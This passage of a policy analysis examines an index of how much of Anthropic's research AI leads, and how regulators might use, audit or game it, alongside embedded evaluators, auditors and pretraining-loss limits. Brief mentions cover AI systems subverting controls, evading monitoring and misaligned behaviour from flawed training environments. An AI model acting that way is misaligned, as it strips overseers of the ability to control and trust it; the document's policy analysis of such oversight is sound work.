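Such a test checks only the judge. Checking the research agent's search as well requires access to the original messages, code and agent logs.

Companies would also have to publish the figures often and on fixed dates, so that they couldn't wait for a month when the figures looked good. In the bell-curve example, the AI-led share rises from 9% to 26% between June and August. A regulator that received figures twice a year could learn of such a change long after it happened.

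### What a rule tied to AL4 or AL5 would do

A government could forbid AL5, cap the AI-led share, or use either level to trigger closer inspection. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) mentions related choices policymakers may face, including whether to require a minimum of human involvement and how to match regulatory thresholds to the real pace of automation.

A ban on AL5 would require a person somewhere in every category of work. It would forbid the fairly harmless practice of letting an agent remove duplicates from training data every night with nobody watching, but would allow Claude to choose the training mixture for a $200 million model as long as somebody approved the choice, however quickly.

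A cap on the AI-led share has a different weakness, which is that the company chooses where to reduce Claude's role. Suppose the limit is 25% and the 378 finest categories count equally. Anthropic would have to bring its AI-led categories down from about 98 to 94 by directing Claude step by step in four of them. It would sensibly pick the four where this was least disruptive, perhaps formatting charts and updating test machines, and leave Claude in charge of the experiments that matter most.

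A cap could also restrict safety research more than other work. In July, the AI-led share of compute in safety research was about twice that in the rest of Anthropic's research and development. Exempting safety research would avoid this but give companies a reason to relabel other work as safety research.

With any exact limit, the judge's mistakes could also determine whether a company appears to have broken it. If the judge misclassifies 15% of the work next to the AL4 boundary, a reported 26% is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 31%, so a company that appears to have broken a 25% limit could be within it.

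Such errors matter less when the index is used to trigger an inspection, because a false alarm takes some of the evaluators' time but doesn't stop anyone's work. The trigger would also work better if it were based on a short list of sensitive categories instead of the overall share. For example, the first AL4 rating for changing the software that monitors agents, or for deciding what permissions they get, could require an outside review within two weeks. One category out of 378 barely moves the overall share, but a mistake in one of these could weaken the controls on everything else.

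### Lowering the score without changing the work

Anthropic sells AI and is preparing to go public, so it now has at least as much reason to look highly automated as to look cautious. A rule that penalized high automation would give it more reason to look less automated, so a fall in the reported AI-led share just after the rule took effect would be weak evidence that people had taken work back from AI.

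The easiest way for a company to get around a limit is to add approvals. Under an AL5 ban, it would only need a person to click once at the end of each job. Under an AL4 cap, it could have Claude stop after every step, propose the next one and wait for a person to press "continue". The record would then look like AL3, with a person making each decision, although Claude was still choosing the method.

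Evaluators could test whether those decisions are real by planting faults in the work that reaches reviewers. If an attentive reviewer has an even chance of noticing each fault, the chance of missing five in a row is

0.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 3%

Somebody who misses all five faults is probably not reading. Evaluators must run the test carefully, because they have to remove any fault that gets through before it does damage. They could also give a category the lower level only if people regularly change what Claude proposes.

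If categories count equally, a company could lower its AI-led share by splitting tasks. For example, if 98 of 378 categories are AI-led (25.9%), dividing 15 of the others in two would reduce the share to 98 of 393, or 24.9%, just under the 25% limit. Freezing the list of categories and letting outsiders set the weights would prevent this.

A company could also lower its share of AI-led tasks by moving work out of the departments that the index covers. Suppose 800 of a data preparation team's 1,000 tasks are AI-led. If the team becomes a separate subsidiary, the company's AI-led tasks fall from 3,900 of 15,000 to 3,100 of 14,000, or from 26% to 22%. Defining the work by what it affects would prevent this. Anything that changes a model, its training data or the software that trains it would count, whoever employs the person or runs the agent. Compute records would help to enforce this rule.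 If a tenth of the chips used for AI research and development served teams outside the index, evaluators would know to examine those teams.

A laboratory could also avoid a higher level by keeping poorer records. If staff made plans in unrecorded calls or set agents to keep shorter logs, the judge would have less evidence of what Claude had decided. Tax authorities often estimate a business's income when it can't produce receipts. Similarly, a regulator could assign the highest plausible level to any category with too little evidence, which would give laboratories a reason to keep good records.

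### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Most of these checks need someone who can read the company's records and doesn't work for it. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September could carry them out. They would come from several organisations, have access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams, and report incidents.

The day after publishing the index, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner for embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. But there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

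Anthropic will pay Accenture, which creates a conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but if it spends $1 billion building an evaluation business, that business will need AI companies to keep hiring it, and a harsh report on one could deter the others. Financial auditors have long had the same conflict.

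On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. It states that evaluators need expertise and independence, and defines independence as holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it. METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic, meets the independence standard more easily than Accenture does.

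Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic may still be able to remove evidence, as it did from METR's November assessment, much of which predates this arrangement. METR at least had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended significantly on it.

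Redaction should be less of a problem for the index than it was for that assessment. Evaluators could re-rate 100 random categories and publish how often they agreed with Anthropic's judge and how many categories they would move across the AL4 boundary. Rivals would learn nothing about training models from either number. No such check appears to have been published by early December.

Other laboratories are only beginning to admit evaluators in this way. A notice on the page of Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) announces a pilot towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI. Huo's public radio report, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), describes doubts about the science of testing as well as the evaluators' independence.

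### The auditors due by 31 December

The US government has also asked for outside checks. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards will follow in January. Faisal notes that companies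 face no penalty for missing a deadline.

These commitments concern the safety of models, and an auditor could fulfil them without looking at who does the research. But six companies with outside auditors would be a better starting point for a common index than one company reporting its own figures. The auditors would need the same list, the same reference cases and similar access, and hiring them would not guarantee any of these.

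### Other ways to track automation

In a paper published in March 2026, Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics and argue that these are most useful in combination because each makes up for weaknesses in others. Many of the metrics concern oversight, which they define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They are ultimately concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

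Automation can widen or narrow the gap, so an AI-led share of 26% doesn't show which size the gap is. Agents leave detailed logs and can take over routine work, which gives people more time to check results. But they produce more code and decisions to check, and people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge needed to spot errors.

One of their examples shows how combining measures can help. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions and reviewers also find more defects in its work, there is good reason to worry. More AI involvement with fewer defects would be less alarming, provided people were still looking for defects.

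The table compares the index with five of their metrics and with pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text.

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI-led share | Whole kinds of work passing from close direction to supervision | Speed, quality, and which of that work matters most |
| How researchers spend their time | People moving from doing work to checking it | Unattended work, which takes nobody's time |
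| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Influence over the few choices with the largest effects | Many small choices that add up |
| Lists of what AI has permission to do | Power that agents hold, even if they rarely use it | How often agents use it, and how well |
| Incidents of AI subverting controls | Failures of oversight that actually happened | Subversion that nobody noticed |
| Capital's share of research spending | Machines replacing paid staff across the company | The reason for the change |
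| Pretraining loss | Better prediction, whoever or whatever achieved it | Later training, and who did the research |

The capital share is the easiest of these to misread. If a laboratory spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff, capital accounts for 80% of its spending. Doubling the computing budget for a larger training run raises this to 89%, even if employees work exactly as before. But accountants can check the capital share without reading chat messages, so a company would find it harder to manipulate than the AI-led share.

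Permission lists are also fairly easy to verify, and Chan and colleagues count them among the most practical starting points for companies. They would complement the index well, because automation levels don't reflect unused permissions. A regulator would want to know that an agent has permission to delete training data, even if it has never done so.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

A different approach limits what a laboratory produces, regardless of how the laboratory works. Training a language model usually has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, across an enormous collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and gets rewards for success.

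Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens the loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>)

A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>, where *L* is the loss, so "log-perplexity" and loss are the same number.

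OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures on 22 November. Faisal (2026) reports them in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. They would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

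He presents it as a benchmark that works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process", which is its main advantage over the index. A laboratory whose staff did everything by hand would still reach the limit if its model became good enough, even though its AI-led share would stay at zero.

Comparing laboratories is difficult here as well. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the logarithms in the formula add up to −900 for both. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90, and one that uses 1,300 has a loss of 0.69. The second would appear to have reached Pachocki's window without being any better. Using the same text for every model and dividing by the number of characters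 instead would remove the difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could make such a shared test fairly easily.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports these drawbacks in detail.

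First, loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

A company could also deliberately worsen its model's loss while barely reducing the model's real ability. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite if it gave Z no chance of appearing. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, such as training data that worsens prediction in a way that is hard to undo. Larsen and colleagues therefore want auditors who can read the training code and try to bring out abilities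 that a company has hidden.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains models in thousands of simulated settings, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while a limit stopped them from using them. Capabilities could then jump if the limit ended, or if someone broke it or stole the methods. They call this an overhang and note that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates one. A cap on the AI-led share would create one too, because a laboratory could keep improving Claude while restricting what it led, then hand it hundreds of categories on the day the cap ended. Larsen and colleagues still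 support a loss limit, preferably with limits on new training methods too, because an imperfect standard could gain time and be improved later.

Kaplan would add three measurements to loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research and development. The third is close to the purpose of the index, but an automation level doesn't measure speed, so he would need something more like METR's estimate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) likewise argues that AI's share of the work of developing new models deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance tests. The index would work better as a measure of that share than as the basis for a limit.

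### Amodei's plan and its critics

Amodei's November principles for legislation come closest to a legal rule about AI-led research. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. They would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks the measurements he proposes could work together with the waiting period.

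Regulators couldn't use the index in its present form to enforce that wait, because it doesn't record which model did the work. A company could comply while keeping its AI-led share at 26% throughout, if it used only its older model. It could also break the rule with a share of 1%, if that 1% was the new model designing its successor. Inspectors would need agent logs sorted by model, which should be much easier to check than an automation level.

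Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The index gives some grounds for the accusation. Rating hundreds of categories and hosting evaluators costs a large company little relative to its revenue but could be a serious burden for a small one, and a standard built around Anthropic's records and working habits would suit Anthropic best. Applying the requirement only to companies that use more than a certain amount of training compute would relieve the small ones, but a market leader would still benefit from a rule that slows everyone at once.

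Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make a dangerous race worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is currently winning. This doubt is a reason for a public body to take over the measurements from Anthropic and control the list, the weights and the publication dates. Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators partly addresses the concern, although the company still picks them.

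Disclosure can also help competitors, which could speed up the race it is meant to slow. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives rivals a clearer picture of where it stands, but decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks OpenAI for accepting a real disadvantage. For the index, the danger comes mostly from publishing detailed results. A rival learns little from the 26% figure, but would learn where to automate next from a list of the 98 categories that Claude leads.

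Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. Totals protect confidentiality less when few companies report. If two report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's, and if three report, each can work out the average of the other two. Totals would be safer with six companies reporting. But an industry average would not show the public that one laboratory had gone far ahead of the rest, which is the case that matters most for pacing.

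The last objection is that Anthropic chose what to measure and could have left out whatever looked bad. Publishing the method helps only partly, because readers can't see the measures Anthropic rejected. Chan and colleagues offer a modest remedy. Outside groups can estimate researcher headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources, without anyone's permission. If a company reported that people still directed most of its research, but its models were improving quickly and its research staff was shrinking, a regulator would have good reason to ask for its records.
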